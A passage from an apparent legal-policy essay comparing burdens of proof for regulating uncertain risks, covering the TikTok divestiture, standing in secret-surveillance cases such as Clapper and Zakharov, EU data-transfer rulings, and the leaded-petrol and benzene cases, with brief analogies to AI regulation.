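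Another critic wants courts to be stricter whenever the government restricts speech in the name of security. Sharp (2026), in *Judicial Underreach*, argues that the Court should have addressed who controls a central platform for public debate, which would have required more rigorous scrutiny. But the D.C. Circuit did address that question, assumed that the strictest test applied, and reached the same result. A stricter test would add little unless judges also deferred less on the facts.

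The reply to these critics is that waiting for proof of espionage defeats the purpose of prevention. Once a foreign service has copied a database, no court order can get it back, and a competent service will try to leave no evidence. Wang and Lee themselves concede that digital systems may be too opaque for the government to produce concrete proof that anyone has transferred data or manipulated content. But they argue that this should not give the government a "blank check", and they want courts to develop standard criteria for judging claims about security risks.

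Requiring proof of a successful theft would be unreasonable. But a government could say of almost any technology company that its misconduct would be hard to detect, so that difficulty alone cannot justify a restriction. The government also needs an independent reason to suspect this company more than others.

### What carried the ruling

The Court had several such reasons in TikTok's case. It acknowledged that collecting data is common practice, but TikTok differed in its scale and in China's legal power over ByteDance, and China had spent years gathering data on Americans by other means. The Court also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its holding. TikTok objected that other apps could collect just as much data, but the Court replied that Congress need not address every part of a problem at once.

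An American AI developer could match TikTok's scale, but it would not be under a foreign adversary's legal control, and it might bring its own First Amendment claim.

The remedy also helped the government's case. The Court called it a "conditional ban", which would end as soon as ByteDance sold. The government did not contest that a sale within the Act's 270 days was commercially infeasible, but ByteDance could still sell later and bring the app back. The D.C. Circuit blamed much of the difficulty of selling on Chinese export rules, which restricted the transfer of the algorithm.

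### A year without enforcement

TikTok went offline only briefly. When he returned to office in January 2025, President Trump ordered a 75-day delay in enforcement. Chemerinsky doubted that he had the authority, because the Act allowed an extension only if a sale was making progress, and ByteDance had shown no interest in selling. By July 2025 Trump had paused the law three times, according to Engadget's *the letters that let Apple and Google ignore the TikTok ban*. The Justice Department assured Apple in writing that the company had broken no law by continuing to serve TikTok, and "irrevocably" gave up any claims against it. Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Government's Astonishing Constitutional Claims on TikTok*, accused the department of nullifying Congress's powers over foreign affairs whenever the President found them inconvenient.

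TikTok therefore kept running for a year under the ownership that Congress had judged too dangerous. That delay is hard to reconcile with the urgency of a law that the courts had reviewed so quickly, but it does not show that Congress was wrong, since successful spying might never be discovered.

In January 2026 a joint venture led by Oracle and the investment firms MGX and Silver Lake took over TikTok's American data and operations, MeriTalk reports. Trump determined that this was a qualified divestiture. Techdirt notes that ByteDance kept 19.9% and that users stayed on the same app. That stake is just under the 20% at which the Act treats a company as controlled by a foreign adversary. The Act also covers a company under an adversary's direction, whatever the stake. A Reuters report carried by Hiru News had said that ByteDance would keep ownership of TikTok's American business operations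 but cede control of the data, content and algorithm. Oracle's cloud would hold users' data, much as in the proposal that officials rejected in 2022, but this time American investors owned most of the venture.

A separate 2022 law still barred TikTok from federal employees' work devices. In July 2026 the Justice Department (2026) advised that the law no longer applied, because the venture was independent of ByteDance and had revised the algorithm and the security programme. Techdirt objected that the law covers apps from any entity "owned by ByteDance Limited", and that ByteDance still owned a significant share. The White House budget director accepted the department's advice and told federal agencies on 10 August that their staff could use TikTok on government devices again (Vought, 2026, *Rescission of M-23-13*).

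## Secret surveillance: must a person prove they were watched?

The US government won against TikTok without proving that China had ever obtained Americans' data from the app. Citizens sometimes make the same kind of argument against their own governments. They can show that the state has the legal power, and often the equipment, to listen to their calls, but they cannot show that anyone has listened, because the surveillance is secret. The US Supreme Court has ruled that such people could not sue, while European courts have heard their cases and sometimes ruled in their favour.

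### Who may sue

Before judges consider whether a surveillance power is lawful, they ask whether the person challenging it is entitled to do so, a requirement American lawyers call standing. The US Constitution limits federal courts to "cases" and "controversies", so a plaintiff must show an injury that is concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent. The injury must also be traceable to the challenged measure, and a ruling in the plaintiff's favour must be able to remedy it.

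The European Convention on Human Rights, a treaty between European states, requires an applicant to be the "victim" of a violation. Applicants to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which enforces the treaty, must normally show that the measure they are complaining about directly affected them. The Court does not hear complaints on behalf of the general public.

Both tests decide whether a person can challenge the surveillance in court. The court won't rule on whether the surveillance is lawful unless the person passes, and even then the person may lose.

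### *Clapper* and the chain of feared events

In 2008 Congress added section 702 to the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which allows the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence to authorise surveillance of foreigners abroad for up to a year at a time. A special surveillance court approves the general procedures, but the government no longer has to show probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Officials may not target Americans, though they may pick up an American's conversation with a foreign target.

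A group of lawyers, journalists and human rights organisations sued on the day the law took effect. One lawyer, Sylvia Royce, represented a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay and took calls from his brother, a student in Germany. The plaintiffs argued that there was an "objectively reasonable likelihood" that the government would intercept conversations like these. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), five of the nine justices held that this was not enough. A threatened injury, wrote Justice Alito, must be "certainly impending", and this one depended on five things happening:

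1. Officials would have to target the plaintiffs' foreign contacts.
2. They would have to use section 702 and not some other surveillance power.
3. The surveillance court would have to approve their procedures.
4. The interception would have to succeed.
5. The plaintiffs would have to be taking part in the particular conversations that officials intercepted.

Alito's main objection was that the plaintiffs were guessing what other people would decide. They did not know whom the government was targeting, and section 702 permitted the surveillance they feared but did not require it. The second step raised a further problem, because if officials listened under a different power, the injury would not be traceable to section 702.

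A chain like this does lower the probability of the final step. If each step had an 80% chance of following from the one before, all five would happen only 33% of the time. But the plaintiffs made many calls, and a single interception would have injured them. Suppose the first three steps had already happened and each of 500 calls independently had a 1% chance of interception. The chance that officials would intercept at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or about 99%. Making more calls does not make the steps that all the calls share, such as the surveillance court's approval, any more likely, so the argument should have been mainly about the probability of those steps, which the majority did not estimate.

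In a footnote, Alito conceded that the Court had not always required literal certainty of harm and had sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of it. He left open whether this was a different test, because he thought the plaintiffs' chain of inferences was too weak to meet it anyway.

One of those earlier cases shows the kind of evidence the majority wanted. Farmers who grew ordinary alfalfa had challenged a decision to deregulate a genetically engineered variety that might contaminate their crops. They showed that growers were planting the new variety in all the main seed-producing areas, that bees carry pollen at least two to ten miles, and that their farms were well within that range. This was good evidence of capability, and the farmers did not have to wait until a crop was contaminated. Their prediction relied on how bees behave, while the plaintiffs in *Clapper* had to predict what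 officials would choose to do.

In China Telecom's case, the FCC also had to predict what officials would do, but a private plaintiff gets none of the deference the FCC received and has to prove specific facts.

The plaintiffs also argued that they had already suffered an injury, because they were avoiding some calls and travelling to meet people in person. Alito replied that people cannot "manufacture standing" by spending money to guard against a danger that is not certainly impending. Otherwise, anyone with a reasonable fear could gain the right to sue by spending money on precautions.

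### Breyer's argument from motive and capacity

Justice Breyer, joined by three colleagues, thought the harm was about as likely as most events that common sense leads people to expect. The plaintiffs were discussing terrorism suspects with people abroad, the kind of conversation section 702 covered. The government had a strong motive to listen, since its job was to find out about such suspects and their contacts. It had also listened before, and Scott McKay, another of the lawyers, said officials had intercepted about 10,000 calls and 20,000 emails involving one of his clients.

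The government also had the capacity to intercept communications on a large scale. Breyer cited a newspaper report that the National Security Agency collected 1.7 billion a day. The surveillance court was not much of an obstacle. In 2011 the government made 1,676 applications and withdrew two. The court approved the rest, 30 of them with changes.

The government did not deny having the motive and capacity to intercept the communications, so Breyer thought it should have to give some special reason why the interceptions would not happen. He also doubted that courts insist on certainty, and asked whether judges would turn away homeowners who faced a 60% risk of flooding from an unlawful dam just because the risk was not 90%.

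Breyer's argument about probability is stronger. An event can depend on other people's decisions and still be very likely, especially when it is their job to make it happen. Alito's point about tracing the injury to section 702 is harder to answer. Officials had intercepted communications of McKay's client under the older law, so McKay already had reason to be careful before section 702 existed. Breyer replied that the new law covered some conversations that the old one did not, but he could only infer that officials would use it to intercept them.

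### A Russian editor and the equipment on the phone networks

Roman Zakharov, a magazine editor who chaired the St Petersburg branch of a press freedom group, sued three mobile operators in December 2003 for installing equipment that let Russia's Federal Security Service intercept anyone's calls. He offered two court orders as evidence that officials tapped phones before asking permission. One, issued in July 2003, authorised the interception of a man's calls from April that year. The Russian courts refused to consider the orders because they concerned other people. They held that Zakharov had not proved that anyone had intercepted his calls, and that installing the equipment did not in itself interfere with his privacy.

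*Roman Zakharov v. Russia* (2015), a judgment of the European Court of Human Rights, describes a 1999 ministerial order that required Russian operators to connect their networks to a remote terminal controlled by the security services or police. Officials could use the terminal to capture everything a subscriber said and wrote, or only the numbers, times and locations. Interception had to be possible within thirty seconds of a command. The operator gave the terminal a password, which the terminal then changed, and the order prohibited the equipment from recording whose calls officials had intercepted. Russian law required a judge's permission in most cases, but officials did not have to show it to the operator.

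Zakharov could therefore prove in some detail what the security services were able to do, but he had no evidence that they had ever done it to him, and the Russian government said they had not.

### From *Klass* to *Zakharov*

The European Court of Human Rights had faced this difficulty before, in *Klass and others* (1978). A group of German lawyers challenged a law that let the authorities open mail and listen to phone calls to protect state security, without requiring officials to tell people afterwards. At the hearing, Germany's representative said that nobody had ever ordered surveillance of these lawyers. The court held that this made no difference to whether they were victims.

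The judges reasoned that if people had to know about surveillance before they could complain of it, secrecy could reduce their right to privacy "to a nullity". The law also affected everyone who used the post or the telephone, because the threat of being overheard discourages people from speaking freely. The lawyers still lost, because the judges found that German law contained adequate safeguards against abuse, according to the Estonian human rights guide Inimõiguste giid's *Klass ja teised vs. Saksamaa*.

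Later rulings were inconsistent. In some, the mere existence of a surveillance law was enough. In others, applicants had to show a "reasonable likelihood" that the security services had gathered and kept information about them. *Zakharov* replaced both lines with a single approach, in which judges consider two things:

- **Who the law covers.** The applicant must belong to a group that the law targets, or the law must allow officials to intercept anyone's communications.
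- **What remedies exist at home.** If people who suspect surveillance have no effective way to challenge it, the applicant does not have to show any risk that officials used it on him. If they do have one, he must show that his personal situation puts him potentially at risk.

The Russian system covered every mobile phone user, and people who were never told of an interception had no effective way to contest it. Zakharov therefore counted as a victim without having to show that his work for journalists made him a more likely target.

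The judges then unanimously found that Russia had violated the right to respect for private life and correspondence, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *Secret surveillance in Russia violates the right to privacy*. Officials had direct access to the networks and were technically able to intercept communications without a judge's approval, which made the system "particularly prone to abuse". Without records of interceptions, supervisors could not discover unlawful ones.

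The court examined how well the safeguards worked as well as what the system could do. Zakharov had obtained notes from three Russian district courts describing their own practice. One never refused a request for interception, and none of the three ever asked officials for further supporting material. Prosecutors were supposed to supervise the system, but in 2007 an official from the Prosecutor General's Office had to ask a campaign group for the unpublished parts of the 1999 order, because the ministry had not supplied them. Zakharov had proved what the system could do, and the Strasbourg judges held that the government had to show that supervision worked in practice, but Russia produced no inspection reports.

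A state that can do so may win. The Council of Europe, which the Strasbourg court is part of, lists the outcome of *Kennedy*, a 2010 case against the United Kingdom, as no violation.

### *Schrems II*: judging a country by what its law permits

The European Union's Court of Justice, a separate court in Luxembourg, applied similar reasoning to American surveillance. EU law in principle allows companies to send personal data to another country only if that country protects it adequately. In 2016 the European Commission decided that the United States did so under an arrangement called the Privacy Shield. Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian who had used Facebook since 2008, complained to the Irish data regulator that American law and practice did not protect the data that Facebook moved to its American servers. An Irish court referred the dispute to the Court of Justice.

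In July 2020, the Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the Privacy Shield decision in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), usually known as *Schrems II*. The court found that American law let intelligence agencies collect more than was strictly necessary and gave Europeans no effective way to enforce their rights in court. The breadth of section 702, one of the laws in question, helped to bring down the transatlantic agreement. Seven years earlier, American plaintiffs had failed to get a ruling on whether that power was lawful. Schrems did not have to prove that an American agency had read anything of his.

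Unlike the plaintiffs in *Clapper*, he was helped by doubt about American safeguards, because EU law prohibits transfers unless the data will be protected. But the remedy was limited, since the Luxembourg judges could not stop American surveillance and they upheld another legal basis for transfers, the standard contract clauses approved by the Commission (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020). Facebook was already using those clauses for much of its data.

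### *Latombe* and the replacement agreement

In 2022, the United States limited surveillance through a new executive order and set up a Data Protection Review Court to hear Europeans' complaints. The Commission approved a replacement agreement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament acting in a private capacity, asked the EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, to annul the approval. He argued that the review court was not independent and that American agencies still collected data in bulk without proper oversight, according to SCL's *EU General Court rejects legal challenge to EU-US data transfer framework*.

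The General Court dismissed Latombe's claim on 3 September 2025. *Transatlantic data transfers*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, says the court "looked past standing issues" and ruled directly on whether American law gave enough protection. The General Court found that the review court's judges had safeguards for their independence, including protection from removal without a valid reason. On bulk collection, it pointed to the review court's power to review surveillance afterwards, as King & Spalding's *Framework Intact, For Now* (2025) reports. Latombe lost for much the same reason as the German lawyers in 1978. In both cases, judges examined the surveillance power without proof that anyone had used it on the claimants, and decided that the controls were good enough.

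Controls can change, however. The General Court assessed American law as it stood when the Commission approved the agreement, under the Biden administration. EU Law Analysis (2025) objects that the Court of Justice has in the past looked at the situation at the time of the appeal. The date matters when a case depends on what a government may do, because a new president can quickly revoke an executive order. The General Court answered that the Commission must keep watching the American system and can amend or cancel its approval.

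Latombe appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October 2025 (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025). Since then, *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court ruling that bears on the independence of American regulators, and other American developments have raised further doubts about the agreement. In November 2026, EU and US officials said that neither the ruling nor other recent and ongoing legal developments threatened it (Duball, *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, 2026).

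### When nobody can prove an incident

The argument for the European rule is that the state controls the evidence. A state that watches people secretly also keeps the only records of it or, as in Russia, makes sure that there are none. If courts demanded proof of an interception, a state could escape review by keeping its surveillance secret, and the systems with the worst supervision would be the hardest to challenge.

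This argument justifies only hearing a case, because missing evidence does not prove that officials abused their power. Hearing a case by mistake also does little harm, since a state with a lawful system loses some time defending it and then wins, as Germany did.

A government that wants to restrict a company can use the argument too, but it usually needs it less, because a regulator can often demand the company's records. Zakharov had no such power over the Federal Security Service. The argument is more useful to someone from whom the government withholds information, such as an AI developer trying to answer evaluations that the government has not disclosed.

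Alito denied that his ruling put section 702 beyond review. The surveillance court checks whether the government's procedures comply with the Fourth Amendment, which prohibits unreasonable searches. If prosecutors want to use what officials have collected, they must notify the person affected, who can then challenge it. A phone or internet company can also contest an order to assist, and it knows whether it has received one. One company did this under an earlier law, and a special appeals court upheld the orders in 2008.

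Under the Strasbourg court's test, good remedies of this kind would make it harder for an applicant to have a case heard. But they would not have helped many of the plaintiffs in *Clapper*. A journalist whose source is overheard will be notified only if the government uses the conversation in legal proceedings, and a phone company may see little reason to pay to fight for her privacy.

Alito's more basic reply was that courts should not let someone sue merely because nobody else can. Standing keeps judges from supervising the elected branches, which the Court has been especially reluctant to do in intelligence matters. On this view, Congress wrote section 702 and can repeal it. This is a serious argument about democracy, but it relies on voters to control a power whose use they cannot see.

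Alito also worried about what a lawsuit might reveal. At the hearing, someone had suggested that the government could tell a judge privately whether it was intercepting the plaintiffs' communications. He answered that a terrorist could then find out whether he was under surveillance by suing and seeing whether the judge dismissed the case. This is a good reason not to make standing depend on whether the plaintiff is really a target. The European rule avoids the problem because the judges examine the law and its safeguards and don't need to know whom officials are watching.

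## Leaded petrol and benzene: when a possible danger becomes a significant risk

Proving that a chemical caused harm can be as hard as proving secret surveillance, even when everyone knows the chemical is there. In the 1970s every American had some lead in their blood, but it came from food, old paint and car exhausts, and an ordinary blood test could not distinguish between these sources. Refiners had added lead to petrol since 1923 because it lets engines run at higher compression.

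The Clean Air Act allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In November 1973 the EPA ordered refiners to reduce lead in stages over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. It had concluded that lead from exhausts posed "a significant risk of harm" to people in cities, especially children. Companies that made the additives sued, and a panel of the D.C. Circuit set the rule aside. The full court reheard the case and upheld the rule by five votes to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). The Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) notes that the two sides disagreed deeply.

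### What "will endanger" means

The companies argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm. Judge Skelly Wright, writing for the majority, answered that a hurricane can endanger a town without harming it. He also pointed to another part of the Act, which lets the EPA begin setting national air standards only for a pollutant that "has an adverse effect" on health. Wright read that phrase as requiring actual harm, and assumed that Congress had deliberately used "endanger" instead for fuel additives.

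Ethyl, one of the companies, argued as a fallback that the harm must at least be "probable", but Wright refused to set a minimum probability. He wrote that danger combines probability and severity, so the public may be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or from a greater risk of a lesser harm. If danger is simply probability times severity, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths is as dangerous as a one-in-ten chance of 100 deaths.

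He relied on *Reserve Mining*, a 1975 case about a company that dumped asbestos-like waste into Lake Superior, the source of several towns' drinking water. Doctors associated inhaled asbestos with cancer, but nobody had shown that swallowing it was dangerous, and a court-ordered study found no fibres in people who had drunk the water for years. The appeals court still told the company to stop because the feared harm was cancer, but gave it a reasonable time to do so because the risk was remote.

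Wright's definition covers only part of the C/H calculation because it leaves out the cost of the restriction. He did count it in the EPA's favour that the agency was reducing lead gradually rather than banning it. He gave no figure for how much danger is enough.

### How exhaust lead reaches the blood

The EPA treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood as a warning level. Public health officials regarded 80 as unmistakable poisoning, and symptoms could appear at 50 or 60. The EPA then worked out how much lead in the air would bring an ordinary man to 40. An earlier experiment had shown that someone who absorbed 60 micrograms a day would eventually reach that level, and an average adult already absorbed 20 to 30 from food. Suppose a man breathes 20 cubic metres of air a day, each containing 5 micrograms of lead, and absorbs 30% of it. From the air alone he absorbs

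20 × 5 × 0.3 = 30 micrograms a day.

With another 30 from food, he reaches 60. Parts of several large American cities had air like this.

Two experiments supported the calculation. In one, prisoner volunteers breathed air with about twice that much lead for 23 hours a day. Their average blood lead level rose from about 20 to 37 in 18 weeks, while the levels of a control group on the same diet hardly changed. In the other, researchers kept a man in a controlled unit for 160 days and labelled the lead in his food with a distinctive isotope to distinguish it from the lead he inhaled. At 2 micrograms per cubic metre, air supplied 28% of the lead in his blood, close to the 29% the EPA had predicted.

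Surveys of the public gave less clear results. A study of seven cities found no correlation between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood. New Yorkers had less lead in their blood than Philadelphians, although New York's air contained more. The EPA attributed this to differences in diet and looked instead at comparisons within each metropolitan area, where city residents consistently had more lead in their blood than suburban ones. In one neighbourhood, women who lived less than four metres from a highway averaged 23 micrograms, against about 17.5 for women at least 38 metres away.

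None of this showed that exhaust lead had made any particular person ill. Wright thought it was enough, because he asked only whether the decision had a rational basis in the evidence. He admitted that the court might equally have upheld a decision not to restrict leaded petrol.

### Wilkey's chain and Wright's pile of studies

Judge Wilkey, in a dissent that two colleagues joined, argued that the EPA's conclusion was arbitrary unless scientists had demonstrated every step from lead in the petrol tank to lead in the bloodstream. He accepted that the agency could take lead from other sources into account, but he wanted it to identify a measurable amount that came from exhausts and show that this amount caused a significant health hazard. He also rejected Wright's distinction between assessing risks and proving facts.

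Wilkey was right that a conclusion becomes more doubtful with each uncertain step it depends on, as in *Clapper*. This weakened the EPA's secondary theory, about small children, which depended on four claims: that city dust is full of lead, that most of this lead comes from exhausts, that many toddlers eat dust, and that their bodies absorb the lead.

But several studies of the same step can strengthen the evidence for it. Wright argued that many inconclusive results can together support a conclusion that none of them could support alone. If four independent studies each had a one-in-five chance of showing a link that did not exist, all four would do so only 0.16% of the time. That calculation assumes the studies share no flaw, but the main surveys all failed to measure how much lead people ate. The two experiments controlled or accounted for diet, so they matter more than their small size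 suggests.

Wilkey thought the best evidence of future harm was past harm, either in fifty years of driving or in a laboratory. Wright replied that exhaust lead had been at its current level for only 15 to 20 years, while the harm might take a lifetime to appear. Everyone in the country was exposed, so researchers had no proper comparison group, and they could not poison people to find out. When the companies objected that the prisoners in the experiment never reached the warning level, Wright observed that they were complaining that it had stopped before it poisoned anyone. People who test whether an AI model can help build a weapon must also stop before they cause harm.

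Judge MacKinnon also dissented. He agreed that the Act was precautionary but thought the danger needed a "rational, demonstrable basis in fact", and he would have sent the rule back to the EPA for another attempt.

Wilkey's complaint about procedure was stronger. The EPA had relied on several studies that arrived late, after other government scientists had severely criticised its earlier evidence. It put the new studies in a public file and gave some to Ethyl, but never announced which ones it would rely on. Wright thought this gave critics enough chance to respond. But with evidence this contestable, the EPA should have told them which studies it was relying on.

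### OSHA's policy on carcinogens

In the benzene case, the danger was better established from the start. Benzene is a solvent and a component of petrol, and by the late 1970s studies had shown that workers who breathed a lot of it were more likely to develop leukaemia. Since 1971, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which protects American workers, had limited benzene in workplace air to 10 parts per million (ppm), averaged over eight hours. In February 1978 it cut the limit to 1 ppm.

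OSHA had little evidence about the effects of benzene at 10 ppm. Government researchers had found at least five times the expected rate of leukaemia among workers at two Ohio plants, and they suggested in an interim report that exposures had generally been below 15 ppm. The exposure estimate was wrong, and OSHA later acknowledged that the study did not show leukaemia below 25 ppm. Dow Chemical found three leukaemia deaths among 594 workers, when 0.2 would have been expected, and those three had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 ppm. But they had probably worked with other suspect chemicals, and the study found no leukaemia deaths among workers exposed to far more benzene.

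OSHA did not try to estimate the risk at 10 ppm. Its policy was to assume that no amount of a carcinogen is safe unless someone proves otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. OSHA estimated that compliance would require $266 million of investment and about $200 million in first-year operating costs, and would reduce the exposure of 35,000 workers. The cost per worker ranged from $1,390 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 in the refineries that produced benzene.

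An industry witness estimated that existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA refused to rely on this estimate, partly because it considered the data too poor and partly because it believed it had to choose the most protective feasible limit in any case.

### A significant risk, more likely than not

An appeals court struck down the new limit, and in July 1980 the Supreme Court agreed by five votes to four in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*. No opinion had a majority, but Justice Stevens (1980) wrote for a plurality. He pointed out that the Act defines a standard as something "reasonably necessary or appropriate" to make workplaces safe. He reasoned that safe does not mean free of risk, since people drive cars and breathe city air without calling either unsafe. OSHA therefore had to find that workers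 faced a significant risk before it could tighten the limit.

Stevens put the burden on OSHA to show, with substantial evidence, that it was "at least more likely than not" that long-term exposure to 10 ppm posed a significant risk to health. This standard applied to whether the risk existed, as with the refugee who faces a one-in-ten chance of persecution. OSHA did not have to show that any worker would probably get leukaemia.

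Stevens wrote that the requirement to show a significant risk was "not a mathematical straitjacket", and gave two examples of what "significant" might mean. If a drink of chlorinated water carries a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer, the risk is clearly not significant. If regularly inhaling petrol vapour carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of death, a reasonable person might well consider it significant. The two figures differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them, largely as a matter of policy.

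Stevens also allowed OSHA to make cautious assumptions about carcinogens that erred toward overprotecting workers, as long as a "body of reputable scientific thought" supported them. For instance, OSHA could choose whichever of two respectable methods predicted more cancers at low doses. But it could not assume that every dose carries some risk, without estimating how much, and require industry to prove otherwise.

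His main worry was how far OSHA's reasoning would reach. Government researchers had listed 2,415 suspected carcinogens in workplaces. If evidence of cancer at some very high dose were enough, OSHA could regulate all of them as strictly as industry could bear, however small the danger. A law that let officials restrict any AI model with some ability to do harm would raise the same problem, because almost every capable model has some such ability.

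Regulators distinguish a hazard, which is something that can cause harm, from a risk, which also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is in actual use. OSHA had proved that benzene was a hazard but only assumed that it posed a risk. The EPA had gone further with lead by calculating how the air in American cities would affect the people who breathed it. Its work would have had a fair chance of passing Stevens's test, although the D.C. Circuit had applied a more lenient one.

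### The other four opinions

Only Chief Justice Burger and Justice Stewart joined all of the plurality opinion. Justice Powell joined most of it, including the requirement to find a significant risk, but not the part with the "more likely than not" rule and the two examples. Three of the nine justices therefore supported that part.

Unlike Stevens, Powell thought OSHA had tried to justify the limit with evidence as well as policy, though he found that it had narrowly failed. He would have let the agency rely on expert opinion if no known method could produce a reasonable estimate of the risk. He also thought the costs of a limit had to bear a reasonable relation to its benefits, a question Stevens left undecided.

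Burger wrote separately to stress that OSHA, not the courts, should judge whether a risk is significant. But he warned the agency against expensive rules for tiny risks, since "perfect safety is a chimera".

Justice Rehnquist also voted to strike down the limit, but because he thought Congress had avoided a hard choice and unconstitutionally left it to an agency. The Act required OSHA to protect every worker "to the extent feasible", and he found nothing in it about how much expense was justified to prevent a given number of deaths.

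Justice Marshall, writing for the four dissenters, accused the plurality of inventing a requirement that Congress had never enacted. After hearing 95 witnesses and collecting more than 50 volumes of evidence, OSHA had found that benzene was dangerous at 10 ppm. Nobody could say how dangerous, because leukaemia can take more than 20 years to appear and few employers had measured what their workers breathed 20 years earlier. Marshall argued that demanding a number would either paralyse OSHA or force it "to deceive the public" with figures based on arbitrary assumptions, while workers bore the consequences of the uncertainty.

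Stevens replied that Marshall was wrong about why OSHA had given no estimate. OSHA had rejected the industry's figure at least partly because it thought only absolute safety was acceptable, he said, so nobody knew whether it could have produced a reasonable estimate of its own.

*The Significant Risk Test and OSHA's Attempts to Regulate Toxic Substances*, a comment in the Ohio State Law Journal, calls the decision "lengthy and confusing" and a major setback for the agency. A year later, in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Powell's argument about cost and upheld OSHA's limits on cotton dust, although the agency had not weighed costs against benefits. Other statutes do require such weighing, including the one the EPA used when it tried to ban asbestos.

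### From high doses to low ones

OSHA issued a new benzene rule in September 1987, this time quantifying the risk. It estimated that 45 years of work at 10 ppm would cause 95 extra leukaemia deaths per 1,000 workers, and that 45 years at 1 ppm would cause 10. It set the limit at 1 ppm, the same limit it had tried to set in 1978.

The estimates depended heavily on the Ohio workers, many of whom had breathed far more than 10 ppm, though for less than a full career. To use such data, an analyst can multiply each worker's exposure by its duration. Nine years at 50 ppm makes 450 ppm-years, and so does 45 years at 10 ppm. If only the total matters, the two workers run the same risk. The analyst then needs a dose-response curve, which shows how risk changes with exposure. The simplest is a straight line through zero. With 95 deaths per 1,000 at 450 ppm-years, it gives

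95 × 45/450 = 9.5

deaths per 1,000 at 45 ppm-years, which is 45 years at 1 ppm. OSHA's own figure of 10 is very close to this.

The data could not establish that the line is straight at low doses. If risk rose with the square of the dose, a tenfold cut in exposure would reduce the risk a hundredfold, from 95 to just under 1. The 95 would also be too high, because it depended on data from higher exposures. If the body could repair all the damage below some level, the risk at 1 ppm might be zero. Several scientists on both sides of the 1977 hearings thought that each person probably has such a threshold, but that it varies greatly and nobody can measure it.

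Errors in estimating past exposures could also distort the risk estimate. If the Ohio workers had breathed five times as much benzene as the analyst believed, each unit of benzene would be only a fifth as dangerous, and the estimate would fall from 95 per 1,000 to 19. This is why the mistake in the 1977 interim report mattered so much. But 19 per 1,000 is still far above one in a thousand. OSHA's estimate for 10 ppm could have been 90 times too high and the true risk would still have been above one in a thousand, so the finding of significant risk was much more certain than the estimate.

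The industry's estimate was two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. That comes to 15 over 45 years, or 0.5 per 1,000, nearly 200 times lower than OSHA's figure for 10 ppm. Some of the gap comes from the choice of curve and data, but the two estimates are also for different levels of exposure. The industry's witness was estimating deaths at the exposures workers actually had, which were often well under the limit. In one survey of 496 exposed petrochemical workers, only seven had breathed more than 5 ppm. OSHA's estimate of 95 deaths per 1,000 was for people who spent a whole career at the legal maximum.

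OSHA had the stronger case that it was answering the legal question, because the Act protects a worker who is regularly exposed for his entire working life. A model tested with its safeguards switched off resembles the worker exposed to 10 ppm of benzene for 45 years. A law about AI would have to make clear to regulators whether it concerns that case or ordinary use.

### Nine years for the same limit

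Workers waited nine and a half years for the limit that OSHA first adopted in 1978. By the industry's estimate, the delay would have caused about three deaths. OSHA's 1987 figures imply about 1.9 extra deaths per 1,000 workers for each year spent at 10 ppm instead of 1 ppm. If all 35,000 workers whom OSHA expected to benefit had breathed 10 ppm throughout, the delay would eventually have caused about 630 deaths. At 2 ppm, it would have caused about 70, and exposure records suggest that 2 ppm is the more realistic assumption.

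In return, the public got the 1987 figures, which estimated how much danger the new limit removed and rested on assumptions that critics could check. The 1978 rule had come with no such estimate. The figures also showed that the new limit still left a risk of about one in a hundred over a career, ten times the level that Stevens had suggested a reasonable person might find significant. Marshall was therefore too pessimistic about whether OSHA could produce a useful estimate, though he was right that it would have to choose a curve that the data could not confirm.

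For benzene, the ruling nevertheless did more to delay protection than to improve the evidence. OSHA made better use of the evidence it had, but it still had to extrapolate from heavily exposed workers to lightly exposed ones, and it arrived at the same limit. OSHA was partly to blame for the delay, because it could have offered a rough estimate of the risk in 1978, when an industry witness had already shown one way to do it, and because it took seven years after the ruling to finish the new rule.

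Stevens had written that even where OSHA could not yet justify a lower limit, it could learn more by requiring employers to monitor the air and give medical tests to workers exposed below the existing limit. It could then tighten the limit if the results were bad. A similar proposal came up when OSHA applied the significant-risk test to cottonseed mills. The evidence of lung disease came from foreign workers exposed to very high levels of dust. According to the Justice Department, every medical expert recommended medical surveillance of workers in the industry, both to protect the most susceptible and to gather the evidence needed to assess the true risk.

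## Testing, banning and classifying a chemical: three burdens compared

Stevens would have let OSHA demand information on weaker evidence than it needed to lower an exposure limit. Congress had already made a similar distinction in the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976. Section 4 requires the EPA to order tests of a chemical that "may present an unreasonable risk" to health or the environment if existing data are insufficient to judge the risk. Section 6 allows the agency to restrict or ban a chemical only if it "presents or will present" such a risk. Courts review both kinds of rule for substantial evidence, so any difference in how hard they are to defend comes from what the EPA has to show.

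### Ordering tests on a suspicion

2-Ethylhexanoic acid (EHA) is a colourless liquid that factories use to make metal soaps and other industrial products. The process uses up all of it, so none reaches consumers. But in the 1980s about 400 American workers handled 20 to 25 million pounds of it a year, and the EPA suspected that some of them got it on their skin. In November 1986 the agency ordered the manufacturers to pay for a 90-day study of EHA's effects on laboratory animals, a study of pregnant animals and a study of how the body absorbs and processes it.

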